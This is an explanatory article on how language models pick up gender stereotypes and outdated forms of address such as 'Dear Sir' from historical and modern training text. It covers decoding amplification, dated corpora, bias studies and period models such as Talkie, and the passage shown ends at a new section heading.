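# Gender Stereotypes and Outdated Forms of Address in Language-Model Output: Historical Text, Measurement and Feminist Critique

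## Language models, written text and gender norms: the background

Gender bias in language-model output is the tendency of programs such as ChatGPT to treat people differently by gender in the text they produce, or to write as if everyone were a man. It can affect the content of a reply, as when every surgeon in a story is male, and its forms of address, as when a letter to a stranger opens "Dear Sir". The bias arises partly because these programs learn from written text, some of it old, and people in 1900 wrote to and about women in ways that few would choose today.

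Talkie, a language model trained on text published before 1931, is an extreme case of the influence of historical text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented it in *Introducing talkie*. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* printed its reply to a question about how a gentleman should call upon a lady at her home. The gentleman comes between two and six on a weekday and sends up his card. If the lady wishes to see him, "she will come down". He may shake hands on parting, and he should call no more than once a fortnight in winter and once a month in summer. The whole reply is in the present tense, as current advice.

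A current assistant such as ChatGPT will most likely treat the same question as one about history, dating the custom, putting the rules in the past tense and perhaps adding that text messages have replaced the card. Present-day websites take much the same approach. The Art of Manliness' *May I See You Home?*, for example, opens with what gentlemen did with calling cards "in the 19th century". The two replies could agree on every detail of the etiquette and still differ, because Talkie's presents the rule as binding, while the assistant's reports that people once followed it. Reporting an old norm is fairly harmless, but applying it to a living person becomes a problem when that person asked for something else, such as a job reference or a letter to the bank.

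Talkie is a research project, but more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which lists writing among the leading uses. OpenAI has since reported 1.2 billion users a week, though Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that this count may include some people more than once. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* reports that writing was the most common work use in OpenAI's 2025 usage study, at 40%. At that scale, even a rare "Dear Sir" or a rare stereotype about women's work or character will appear in many letters and references.

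### What a language model does

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Given the words "The surgeon picked up", it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. In an invented example, "his" might get 0.55, "the" 0.25 and "her" 0.15, with the remaining 0.05 spread over everything else. The program either picks one at random according to these probabilities or takes the most likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the surgeon is a man. Once "his" has been added, the rest of the story tends to treat the surgeon as a man, because the program now predicts from text that includes "his".

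The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text one word at a time. A training procedure compares each prediction with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word more probable. After billions of corrections, the probabilities roughly track how words follow one another in the text. AIhub's *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (2024) gives the usual example of how this produces gender associations. In the training text, "doctor" and "CEO" appear more often with male pronouns than with female ones, while "nurse" and "secretary" show the opposite pattern, and a model can learn these patterns as though they were facts about who holds the job.

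That account is right as far as it goes, but simple word counts do not explain everything. A model's probability for a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A researcher can therefore write the same sentence with "he" and with "she" and see which version a model rates as more probable. AIhub describes an audit that did this with 28 models, using sentences whose other words had almost no correlation with either pronoun in the training text. Most of the models still gave "We appreciate that he's here" a much higher probability than the version with "she". The preference was reversed for a sentence about planning adventurous vacations every year. The models systematically favored "he" in only two of the five sets of sentences, which is too few to conclude that models prefer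 men in general. But every model had preferences for one pronoun or the other that nobody could have predicted from the individual words.

After pretraining alone, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given one question, it may well produce five more, since lists of questions are common in print. Post-training turns it into an assistant and shapes its manners and values. Developers typically first train the model on examples of good replies, then have people or another model grade its new replies, and adjust it to produce more like the ones that score well.

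Post-training can change a model's behavior a great deal with very little text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, pretrained a model on about 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from 1700 to 1913, then used about a thousand examples to turn it into one version of an assistant. Like Talkie, it is a period model, a language model trained only on text from before a set date. They warn that training on examples can substantially shift how a pretrained model behaves, and that ordinary modern examples would have introduced modern habits of language. They therefore built the replies in their examples from words in pre-1913 documents.

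### Stereotypes, norms and the words for people

A stereotype is a general belief about a group that someone applies to its members without evidence about them. For example, a visitor to a hospital ward sees a woman in scrubs and assumes she is a nurse. Most nurses are women, so the visitor's belief about the group may be sound, but the visitor is wrong to treat it as information about this woman, who may be the surgeon.

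A social norm is a shared expectation about how people ought to behave, which others back up with approval or disapproval. One that many families still keep is that the bride changes her surname on marriage and the groom does not. Stereotypes are about what people are like and norms about what they should do, and a text can carry one without the other. Talkie's reply about calling cards makes no claim about women's abilities or temperament. It does lay down in detail who visits, who waits upstairs and who may decline. (The question had already made the man the caller, so Talkie cannot take all the blame for the arrangement.)

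A form of address is the wording used to name or greet the person spoken or written to, such as "Dear Sir", "Mrs" or "Ms" (which doesn't indicate a woman's marital status). Forms of address are difficult for a writing assistant because it has to choose one at the start of a letter, often with little information about the recipient. "Mr" fits both married and unmarried men, but a writer who considers only "Mrs" or "Miss" for a woman has to know or guess whether she is married.

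A masculine generic is a masculine word used for people of any or unknown gender. "Chairman" is one when it means whoever runs the meeting, and so is "his" in "Each applicant must sign his name" on a form that women also fill in. The person who drafted the form may hold no stereotype about applicants. Masculine generics, forms of address and stereotypes overlap in practice. "Dear Sir", in a letter to an unknown reader, is both a form of address and a masculine generic. The writer may use it because of a stereotype (people who run offices are men) or only out of a habit of copying the last letter.

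### Where a sexist reply can come from

A sexist reply can come from old text, present-day text or post-training. People often call all three "biased data", but the distinction matters because a remedy for one may not fix the others.

Old text reflects the norms of the people who wrote it, and a model that learns to predict the text also learns those norms. Old text enters training data partly through digitised books and newspapers and partly through web pages that reprint it, so the date of a web page is a poor guide to the age of the views on it. Click Americana's *Good form*, a present-day page, reprints advice on manners from 1911, including the rule that an unmarried woman of forty might "pose as a girl" if she looked like one, whereas a man of any age was always "a man" in conversation. A developer who collected only pages put online in this century would still collect that one.

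Present-day text also contains sexism. *Do language models have an issue with gender?* (Hafner, 2025) lists some of the text that models learn from, including feminist blogs, corporate diversity statements, men's-rights threads on Reddit and comments under videos by the influencer Andrew Tate. From this mixture, a model can learn that a sentence beginning "women are" will probably continue with a sexist stereotype. Recent text can have a similar effect without any ill will, since an accurate news report about a mostly male profession adds more male pronouns to the training text.

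Developers make deliberate choices in post-training, which can hide, remove, add or reverse a bias. Hafner recalls that early language models answered the question "What is a woman?" with misogynistic stereotypes, and that later ones refused to answer. She thinks this fix is shallow. With two co-authors, she tested 16 models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, and found that all of them had learned a binary notion of gender. Llama and Mistral models often gave "nonbinary" a lower probability than a random word such as "pepperoni" as the ending of "The person that has testosterone is". This is decent evidence that a model can give polite answers while keeping its old associations, but weaker evidence about the assistants in use in late 2026, which are several generations newer than the models Hafner names.

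Studies of language models in hiring have produced conflicting results. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave mid-sized open models 332,044 real job postings and asked whether an equally qualified man or woman should get an interview. Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) found that, for the same resumé, the model was more likely to hire the woman and rated her as better qualified, but recommended lower pay for her. Old text seems an unlikely source of a preference for hiring women. Post-training against discrimination may have produced that preference without removing a pay gap learned in pretraining, but this is only a guess. The two studies may also disagree simply because they used different models and prompts.

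A single letter is just as hard to diagnose. Suppose someone asks an assistant to write to the head of an engineering firm, gives no name, and receives a draft that opens "Dear Sir". The phrase may come from business correspondence of a century ago, or from recent letters, since some people still write this way. It may reflect a recent and widespread assumption that engineers are men. Or graders in post-training may have preferred letters that sounded formal, as this one does. The draft doesn't show which cause is responsible, and asking the assistant doesn't settle the matter, because its explanation is also predicted text. The cause affects which fix would work, since removing all pre-1950 books from the training text would change this greeting only if it came from old books.

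Even Talkie's calling-card rules have a mixed origin, although they look like pure old text. Levine and colleagues also took their post-training examples from historical books, including an etiquette manual of 1859 and a letter-writing manual of 1900, so the rules could have entered during pretraining or post-training. Claude, a modern assistant, then graded Talkie's replies. An earlier, smaller version came out of that grading "speaking in listicles", a list format that comes from web articles and that it could not have learned from an etiquette manual.

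Modern values could enter by similar routes and would be harder to notice than a list. Luo and colleagues traced one later fact in their 1913 model, the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918, to a source volume with a misleading catalogue date. They had no such method for tracing social values from after 1913. They write that these values may also have leaked in, and that finding them would require eliciting particular replies and judging each one.

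To separate the causes, a researcher has to compare models, for example by asking the same question of one model before and after post-training, or of two models that differ only in the age of their training text. Levine and colleagues built two such models, Talkie and a "modern twin" of the same design trained on recent web pages. Their published comparison covers knowledge, numeracy and language understanding, but not gender.

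## How a model comes to repeat the norms of old text

Three things must happen for old text to cause a model to write "Dear Sir". Writers must have used the phrase often enough to make it common in the training text. The model must have learned in pretraining that the phrase is a probable opening for this kind of letter. When someone asks for a letter, the software running the model must then select that opening over the others. This selection can make the model use an opening consistently even if it has only a slim majority in the data.

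### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 30% of the letters to unknown recipients in a model's pretraining text are old, and that 95% of those open "Dear Sir". The other 70% are recent, and 40% of those do. If the model learns these proportions exactly, then

P("Dear Sir") = 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.285 + 0.280 = 0.565

Recent letters supply almost half of that total, so even here it would be only half right to blame old books.

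How often the model then writes "Dear Sir" depends on decoding, the step that turns probabilities into words. The simplest method is greedy decoding, which, as *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, takes the single most probable option every time. "Dear Sir" has 0.565 and all the other greetings share 0.435, so greedy decoding opens every letter with "Dear Sir". In the training text, 43.5% of letter writers chose something else, and their choices never appear. (The example treats a greeting as one choice. A real model writes it piece by piece, and "Dear Sir" and "Dear Sir or Madam" part ways only at the third word.)

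Greedy decoding also makes the output very sensitive to the mix of letters. Old letters need to make up only about 18% of the total to push "Dear Sir" above one half. Below one half, the model would never write "Dear Sir" if all the remaining letters opened with "Dear Sir or Madam". But if the remaining letters were divided among three or four greetings, "Dear Sir" could still be the most common at 40%, and deleting every old letter would not change the output.

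Picking at random according to the probabilities is called sampling. Most chatbots do it, which is why the same question can get different replies. A setting called temperature, T, controls how closely the draws follow what the model learned. For two options with probabilities p and q, the odds of the first become

(p / q)^(1/T)

At temperature T = 1, the model samples each option with its learned probability. Lower temperatures make the likelier option even more probable, and as T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

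Now suppose the user's request contains a formal phrase, perhaps "I beg to enclose", that is three times as common in old letters as in recent ones. A letter containing it is more likely to be an old one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of that rises from 0.30 to

(0.30 × 3) / (0.30 × 3 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.5625

and the probability of the greeting rises with it:

P("Dear Sir" | formal phrase) = 0.5625 × 0.95 + 0.4375 × 0.40 ≈ 0.71

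The user wanted to sound polite and never mentioned a date. But pretraining adjusts a model to use any clue that improves its predictions, and an old-fashioned phrase is a clue to everything else that old letters had in common, including their assumptions about who would open them. With a single alternative greeting, the two effects combine like this:

| Chance of "Dear Sir" (invented figures) | T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 | Greedy |
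| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Request with the formal phrase | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1 |

### From corpus to model

Real models reproduce the proportions in their training text fairly closely, but not exactly. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on OLMo, a model whose makers had published its training text, a corpus of about three trillion tokens named Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, the researchers sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that named the job. Female words were in the majority for only 28 occupations, with "homemaker" highest at 84.8%. The researchers then had the model continue phrases such as "On a typical day, the plumber". Its output correlated strongly with the corpus, but the female share was on average 8.5 percentage points lower than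 in the corpus.

I would not lean hard on the 8.5 points.

The researchers discarded any output that mentioned both genders but counted every gendered word in the corpus sentences. That difference alone could change the average, but it does not explain the correlation as easily.

### How much decoding amplifies a majority

Machine translation offers the clearest evidence that the choice of decoding method affects how often a model uses female pronouns. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared sampling with beam search, a relative of greedy decoding that tracks several candidate sentences and outputs the most probable. In German-to-English translation, sampling produced "she" in 35% of the places where it belonged, and beam search in 4%. For "her" the figures were 33% and 2%. Beam search sometimes replaced female pronouns with male ones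 but never did the reverse.

The comparison is flawed because Roberts and colleagues matched the two systems on overall translation quality by using beam search on a model with far less training, which may account for some of the gap. Their result for translation into German is more persuasive because they used fully trained models. Beam search favored "sie", which is more common than "er" ("he") because it can mean "she", "they" or "you", so in both directions it amplified the more common pronoun.

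In ordinary language models the effect is often small. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had one write stories about people in 60 occupations. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding raised the share of female protagonists only from 78.6% to 81.7%, though opposite shifts, such as more female nurses and more male carpenters, could offset each other in that average. Thaler and colleagues also found that decoding settings and prompt type made little practical difference, together explaining under 3% of the variation in gender. But the lowest temperature they tried was 0.7, which in the invented example raises the probability of "Dear Sir" only from 0.57 to 0.59.

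In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested OLMo 3, a later model in the same family, at temperatures as low as 0.2. For most jobs, the model wrote female characters more often than women's share of those jobs in the American workforce would suggest, and lower temperatures made female characters more likely still. That fits amplification of a majority, though not the majority that old books would predict.

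Some older evidence points the other way. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021) reports that beam search, followed closely by greedy decoding, showed less bias than sampling on several measures, including how gendered words clustered with others. The same methods also produced the least varied text, so it may have contained less for those measures to detect.

Che and colleagues found much larger distortions in diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in no fixed order. One such model, LLaDA, gave a 66% probability to a story's manager being a woman, yet with its default settings it wrote a female manager in only 21% of stories. The software tended to keep only the words that the model rated most probable, which multiplied the odds of the likelier pronoun by about 2.3. This alone should have produced more female managers. But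 the software also filled in the positions where the model was most confident first, which produced surrounding text that leaned male before any pronoun appeared, and the pronoun then matched that text.

Amplification therefore follows from arithmetic when a model makes one choice between fixed probabilities. The effect is largest when the model is near an even split and the settings are far from plain sampling. If the model already gives "his" a probability of 0.97, the settings can raise it by at most 0.03.

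### Style as a cue to date

Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, shows the second effect. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, an article in the historian's newsletter Res Obscura, tested the model and found that the wording of a request shifted the period of the reply. When a request for a poem capitalised "Discoveries", as a Victorian might, Talkie produced rhyming Victorian verse. More modern wording produced something closer to the 1920s. Across 100 separate runs of the question "what year is it?", the median answer was around 1860, some seventy years before the training text ends.

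A present-day assistant responds to such cues much less completely. Underwood (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, reports that giving a contemporary model examples of period prose did not make it write consistently in the style of the period. Further training on a few hundred examples worked better and produced text that fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from authentic text. So a stiff phrase in a request to ChatGPT will not make it write consistently in Edwardian style, but it may make an Edwardian greeting more likely, which is enough to misaddress a letter.

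### How old the training text is

Copyright pushes developers who want free books towards old ones. In the United States, books published before 1929 were in the public domain by 2024, but most books are not, according to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025). The paper also notes a strong desire for more recent text, because historical books can reflect a very different culture. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, includes more than 130,000 books from the Library of Congress, as well as books from Project Gutenberg, a volunteer library of older works. The Pile, Dolma and RedPajama, three other training corpora, also contain books.

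*Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest releases, contains the text of 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library, about 242 billion tokens. About two-thirds of the volumes in the full scanned collection it was drawn from had a usable date, and 89% of those dates fell between 1820 and 1920. The team warns developers to expect sexism, racism and colonial attitudes in the text. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), another of the largest, contains about two trillion tokens, including some two million books from the Internet Archive. Many of the books and periodicals in its cultural collection date from the 18th and 19th centuries or earlier.

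These numbers are small compared with a whole training run. Langlais and colleagues put recent, publicly documented models at 14 to 36 trillion tokens, so the entire Harvard release, used once, would make up between 0.7% and 1.7% of the total. But the share that matters for a greeting is the share of old text among letters to strangers, and old books could supply a far larger share of those letters than of, say, computer code. The 30% in the invented example isn't absurd, though it is not an estimate.

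Most of the rest comes from the web, where the age of text is harder to establish. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a corpus built from a 2019 copy of the web, and estimated that 92% of the pages they sampled dated from 2011 to 2019. They dated each page by when the Internet Archive first recorded its URL. The text on a page can be older than the page itself, so Click Americana's advice from 1911 would count as 21st-century text.

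Automated crawls of the web also copy many of the same old pages again. *RefinedGAW* (2026) tracks an archive of German academic websites through repeated crawls. In February 2013, 92.4% of the text from ordinary web pages was new to the archive. By June 2025, only 40.5% of it was new, and only 8.3% of the text from PDF files. Unless a developer removes the repeats, each crawl adds another copy of the older text to a model's training data. *Dated Data* (2024) documents the same problem with Wikipedia. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama were versions from before 2023, even though the corpus also included a direct copy of the encyclopedia. Feminist critics use the term "value lock" for the wider worry that a model trained on such text will keep reproducing social views that people have since given up.

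Web text does change, however. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, sorted three large web corpora by the year of the crawl, beginning in 2013, and found steady shifts in vocabulary, grammar, topic and meaning. They then trained a small model on each year's text and tested it on every other year's. If L(s, t) is the prediction error on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the cost of using the wrong year is

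ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

This drop in performance grew with the distance between the years, and it was larger for a model trained on the past and tested on the future than for the reverse. Part of the drift comes from the crawling itself, because in 2017 the organisation behind the crawls widened its coverage, and the number of distinct websites doubled in one corpus and tripled in the other two. Text written by AI probably adds to the drift after 2022. The study shows that the choice of crawl years affects what a model learns, but it did not measure attitudes to women, and its crawls cover only a dozen years, whereas a century separates "Dear Sir" from "Hi there".

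Outsiders can check almost none of this for commercial models. Thaler and colleagues say that restricted access to training data has held back research on the origins of bias, which is why so much of the evidence concerns OLMo. They think it reasonable to expect similar biases in closed corpora. That seems right for present-day stereotypes, which are hard to avoid in any large sample of the web. It is less reliable for old text, because a developer can easily leave out a collection of Victorian books or include it three times. Outsiders cannot tell what share of the data dates from before 1950, how often the training repeats that text, or which filters it has passed through.

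### Who wrote the record

Old text is also a poor sample of the people of its time. For a person's writing from 1880 to reach a training corpus, the person had to be literate and find a publisher, a library had to keep the book, and someone had to scan it. Educated men met these conditions more easily than most people. Domestic servants and mill workers left little in print, and much of women's writing was in private letters that nobody published. Women did publish novels and etiquette manuals, and could enforce rules about titles as firmly as men, so the shortage of female authors doesn't explain every old norm. But because of that shortage, a model learns more about women from men's writing than it would from a fair sample.

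Reliable counts of authors by gender are hard to find for the big training collections, and the nearest evidence is indirect. Res Obscura asked 70 runs of Talkie for their profession, age and place of residence. The answers were overwhelmingly male, with a surprising number in London, and the professions included physician, journalist and "Gentleman". Talkie's post-training on etiquette books may also have shaped these answers, so they can't replace a count of authors by gender.

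Modern text has gaps too. Thaler and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women. Dodge and colleagues found that the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages they sampled from C4. India hosted about 3 for every 100 hosted in the United States, and Nigeria far fewer than 1, though many sites use servers abroad, so these figures understate how many pages come from the two countries. The filter used to clear C4 of rude words also disproportionately removed text about gay and transgender people and text in African American English.

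In 1900 an unknown official was usually a man, so "Dear Sir" was a decent guess when writing to one. A model can learn the greeting from letters of that time without learning that the guess depended on most officials being men.

### A century of English in word vectors

The best-known attempt to measure gender norms across old text predates modern chatbots. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) used existing word embeddings for each decade from 1910 to 1990, built from historical American English and Google Books. An embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that a program assigns to a word based on the words around it, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists.

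For each decade they averaged the vectors of words for men ("he", "father") into one point, m, and those of words for women into another, w. They then measured how far each occupation's vector, o, lay from the two points:

bias(o) = ‖o − m‖ − ‖o − w‖

A positive score means the occupation lies closer to the words for women. The average score over a list of occupations is the score for the decade.

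To test the scores, the researchers compared them with the proportion of women in each job. In vectors built from Google News, the scores tracked the 2015 workforce with r² = 0.46, meaning that women's share of a job accounted for a little under half of the variation in its score. (*Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, a later review, gives the correlation as r = 0.50, weaker than the r of about 0.68 that the preprint implies, so the exact strength is uncertain.) The scores also tracked census figures in each decade from 1910 to 1990, and the average score moved towards neutral from the 1950s onwards as more women entered these occupations.

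In a second test, Garg and colleagues used online workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job seemed. The ratings predicted the vectors better than employment did, with r² = 0.66 against 0.41, and when one calculation included both, only the ratings still helped predict them. Text apparently reflects what people believe about a job more closely than who does it. The adjectives most closely associated with women also changed, from words such as "charming", "placid" and "delicate" in 1910 to "maternal", "caring" and "emotional" by 1990. The largest shift came in the 1960s and 1970s, during the women's movement.

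The method depends on lists of words with stable meanings, but many words change meaning over long periods. Alshahrani, Wali and colleagues (2022), in *Roadblocks in Gender Bias Measurement for Diachronic Corpora*, tried a related measure on Arabic texts from before Islam to the present. Some jobs, such as electrician, appear only in the modern texts. The written word for a female pilot also means an aeroplane, and the word for a female teacher also means a school, so a count of working women wrongly includes mentions of aeroplanes and schools. In Chinese, even basic pairs of male and female words had changed. English is easier to measure over a single century, and Garg and colleagues tracked only occupations common enough to appear in every decade.

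Their historical finding still holds. English text from a given decade reflects that decade's assumptions about work, and a program can learn those assumptions without anyone pointing them out. But this kind of word vector represents "nurse" the same way in every sentence and cannot generate text such as a letter. Gadhia and colleagues note that much of the evidence on occupational bias still rests on such vectors and predates AI assistants. Researchers now examine what models write, as in the OLMo studies, or train full language models on text from a single period and question them directly.

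## What models trained only on old text show

Training a model on text of known age is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether models inherit old norms, because the experimenter can change the date of the text and keep the rest of the procedure the same. If a model trained on novels from the 1950s writes about fewer female bosses than one trained on novels from the 2010s, the novels are the obvious explanation. Some researchers take a finished modern model and train it further on dated text. Others train a model from scratch on old text alone, as the makers of Talkie did, which takes more computation.

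### Seven decades of bestsellers

Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, fine-tuned existing models, which takes less computation than training new ones from scratch. They collected 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019, a corpus they call BookPAGE, and sorted them by decade, with 64 to 97 books in each. They then trained three modern models (Llama 3, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral) separately on each decade's novels, which produced 21 models. For the training, they cut the novels into long passages and adjusted the model to finish each passage as the novelist had.

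To test for gender bias, they gave every model the openings of five sentences, such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", and collected 50 completions of each. GPT-4, another language model, then sorted the completions by the gender of the person described. Llama wrote a female CEO in 8% of completions after training on 1950s novels and in 22% after training on 2010s novels. The researchers present this as a rise in women in leadership roles, but it comes from one prompt and one of the three models. The full results are more mixed:

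| Completions describing a woman, 1950s → 2010s | Llama 3 | Gemini | Mixtral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CEO | 8% → 22% | 20% → 22% | 14% → 30% |
| Person who keeps the house | 50% → 18% | 34% → 16% | 32% → 28% |
| Top physics student | 22% → 38% | 32% → 40% | 30% → 26% |
| Nurse | 74% → 76% | 82% → 74% | 76% → 76% |
| Murderer | 2% → 12% | 8% → 4% | 0% → 4% |

Llama's 8% and 22% are 4 and 11 completions out of 50. If the two models had the same tendency, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 9% of the time, or 4% if one counts only the completions about a man or a woman. Madhusudan and colleagues also point to a jump in the 1990s from 4% to 12%, a difference of four completions, and suggest a link with third-wave feminism. GPT-4 misclassified four of the 50 completions the researchers checked by hand.

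The CEOs in Gemini's output hardly changed between the first decade and the last. The researchers ran Gemini at a temperature of 1.5 and the other two models at 1.0. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities of possible next words more even, so the setting may have hidden part of a trend.

The housekeeping result is more convincing because women's share fell in all three models, although only slightly in Mixtral. But men's share stayed at 8% in Llama and fell in the other two. Instead, more completions gave no gender that GPT-4 could identify, for example by describing a visiting team of cleaners. The prompt, about who cleans and maintains the house while the speaker is at work, also doesn't distinguish a wife from outside help. One 1950s completion named three efficient local ladies, Mary, Florence and Ruth.

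The bigger problem is that Llama, Gemini and Mixtral had all learned from recent text before they were trained on the novels, and the later training did not erase what they had learned. One completion from the Gemini model trained on 1980s novels mentions a "sassy 90s vibe". The researchers also built word vectors from the 1950s novels, using the method of Garg and colleagues, and could not score "CEO" because the word was missing from them. They count it as an advantage that their tuned models could answer anyway, but a model can't have learned what a CEO is from novels that never mention one. The model's 8% for "CEO" therefore combines a recent idea of the job with whatever it learned from the novels about men and women.

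Madhusudan and colleagues argue that the bias comes mainly from the books, because three different models gave similar answers after training on the same novels. For example, women made up between 69% and 73% of the nurses in each model's answers, averaged over the decades. This is weak evidence, since the three models had probably learned from much of the same web text and might have agreed about nurses before this training. They agreed less about CEOs, with women averaging 10% in Llama's answers and 26% in Gemini's.

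Novels are also an imperfect record of their own decade. Men wrote most of the bestsellers, though the gap narrowed in later decades. A novelist may also be writing about another time, as Gore Vidal was in *1876*, one of the 1970s books.

### The same idea with BERT

*When More Data Is Not Enough* reports a similar experiment with a less clear result. The researchers took BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words rather than writing replies, and continued its pretraining on English text from separate decades between the 1910s and the 2010s. They compared the gender associations in each version with surveys of people's attitudes and with the proportions of men and women in different jobs.

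The version trained on text from the same decade as a survey did not always fit that survey best, although it should have if models simply absorbed the attitudes of their training text. Adding text from more decades made no consistent difference. Versions trained on an expanding collection, starting in the 1950s, behaved much like those trained on single decades, except that they responded later to major historical events.

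The results for jobs were much steadier. The fit rose and fell across the versions of BERT in almost the same way whether the researchers used employment figures from the 1950s, the 1970s or the 1990s, and only its overall level changed. They conclude that language preserves a long-lasting division of work between men and women better than it tracks short-term changes in opinion.

That would explain why BookPAGE kept associating nurses with women across seventy years. But the original BERT may also have already learned these associations from modern text, with a decade of extra text changing them only a little. The two explanations are hard to separate through further training, because every version starts from the same modern model.

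### Building a period model

Training from scratch removes that starting point. The main difficulty is finding enough text, and period models are small by current standards:

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talkie | 13 billion | English, to the end of 1930 | 260 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | English, 1700–1913 | 54 billion |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | Several cutoffs, 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion |
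| Wieszcz-XIX (largest version) | 349 million | Polish, 1800–1918 | 6.7 billion |

(Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts.)

Talkie's training text includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Levine and colleagues stopped at the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to that date. Every page began as a scan, and software that converts scans to text makes many mistakes. In their tests, a model trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcribers make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts into text that is supposed to contain none.

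TypewriterLM is Luo and colleagues' 1913 model. Almost 98% of its text comes from the Harvard Library books, so it depends heavily on what one American university collected. Luo and colleagues also describe Ranke-4B, a family of models with several cutoffs, by a team of economic historians. Such a family is especially useful for studying norms, since a researcher can ask two models the same question about married women's work, one whose text ends before the First World War and one whose text runs past the end of the Second.

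One researcher, Kocur (2026), trained the three Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX* on a single rented graphics card for about $104. Most of the training documents are newspaper and magazine issues, and about four-fifths of the text comes from one library in Kraków. The largest model's lack of knowledge about later events is fairly convincing. When Kocur asked when the Berlin Wall fell, it gave the year as 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince.

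### How later text gets in

Leakage is the presence of text from after the cutoff in a period model's training data. Misleading catalogue dates often cause it, which is how text about Czecho-Slovakia got into TypewriterLM's training data. The catalogue may date a whole series by its first volume, so the filter let in volumes printed long after 1913. An early version of the model could describe the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues identified the likely source as the journal of the House of Representatives, a series that began in 1789.

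Old books can also contain new text, such as a modern editor's introduction. Levine and colleagues trained a filter to detect anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version of Talkie still named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The released version can still give some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Leakage of later facts seems rare. In a test by Luo and colleagues, Talkie supplied correct further details about 0.9% of 1,025 events after its cutoff, and the best-informed version of TypewriterLM did so for 0.6% of 1,168. But Talkie did so for only 53% of events before its cutoff, and TypewriterLM for only 20%, so both may have learned facts from later text that they cannot recall when asked.

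Post-training can also bring modern influence into a model trained only on old text. After training Talkie on etiquette and letter-writing manuals, Levine and colleagues trained it towards the replies that Claude judged to follow instructions best, and its average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A last round used conversations between Talkie and a larger Claude model. The team accepts that this feedback inevitably makes Talkie's behavior less true to its period, and hopes to use a period model as the judge in future.

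Claude's ratings can change Talkie's advice without Claude mentioning any modern facts. In a hypothetical example, a wife asks how to settle a quarrel, and Talkie writes two replies, one telling her to submit to her husband and the other suggesting that they talk it over. If Claude rates the second as more helpful, and does the same in many similar cases, Talkie will give the first kind of advice less often. Nobody has measured how much this changed what Talkie says about marriage.

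TypewriterLM's makers tried to prevent the problem with a strict rule about vocabulary. If p is a passage from before 1913, V(p) the set of words in it and A a short list of words such as "the" and "this", then a training reply y is acceptable only if

words(y) ⊆ V(p) ∪ A

with small allowances for word endings and scanning errors. This keeps out "teenager" and "gender-neutral". It does not keep out modern opinions, because "women", "equal" and "vote" were all in use well before 1913. A modern AI judge also helped to choose the best thousand replies, and Claude Opus wrote the questions to go with them, which people then checked for anachronisms. For the larger training set, the period model wrote the questions itself, though an AI judge again did the filtering.

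Leaked modern text and modern judges will usually make a period model seem more modern than the old text it was trained on. A sexist reply from Talkie is therefore fairly good evidence of what a model can learn from old text. An egalitarian reply is harder to interpret, because it could come from a progressive author of the 1920s, a misdated book or Claude's influence as a judge.

### Prejudice in a period model's output

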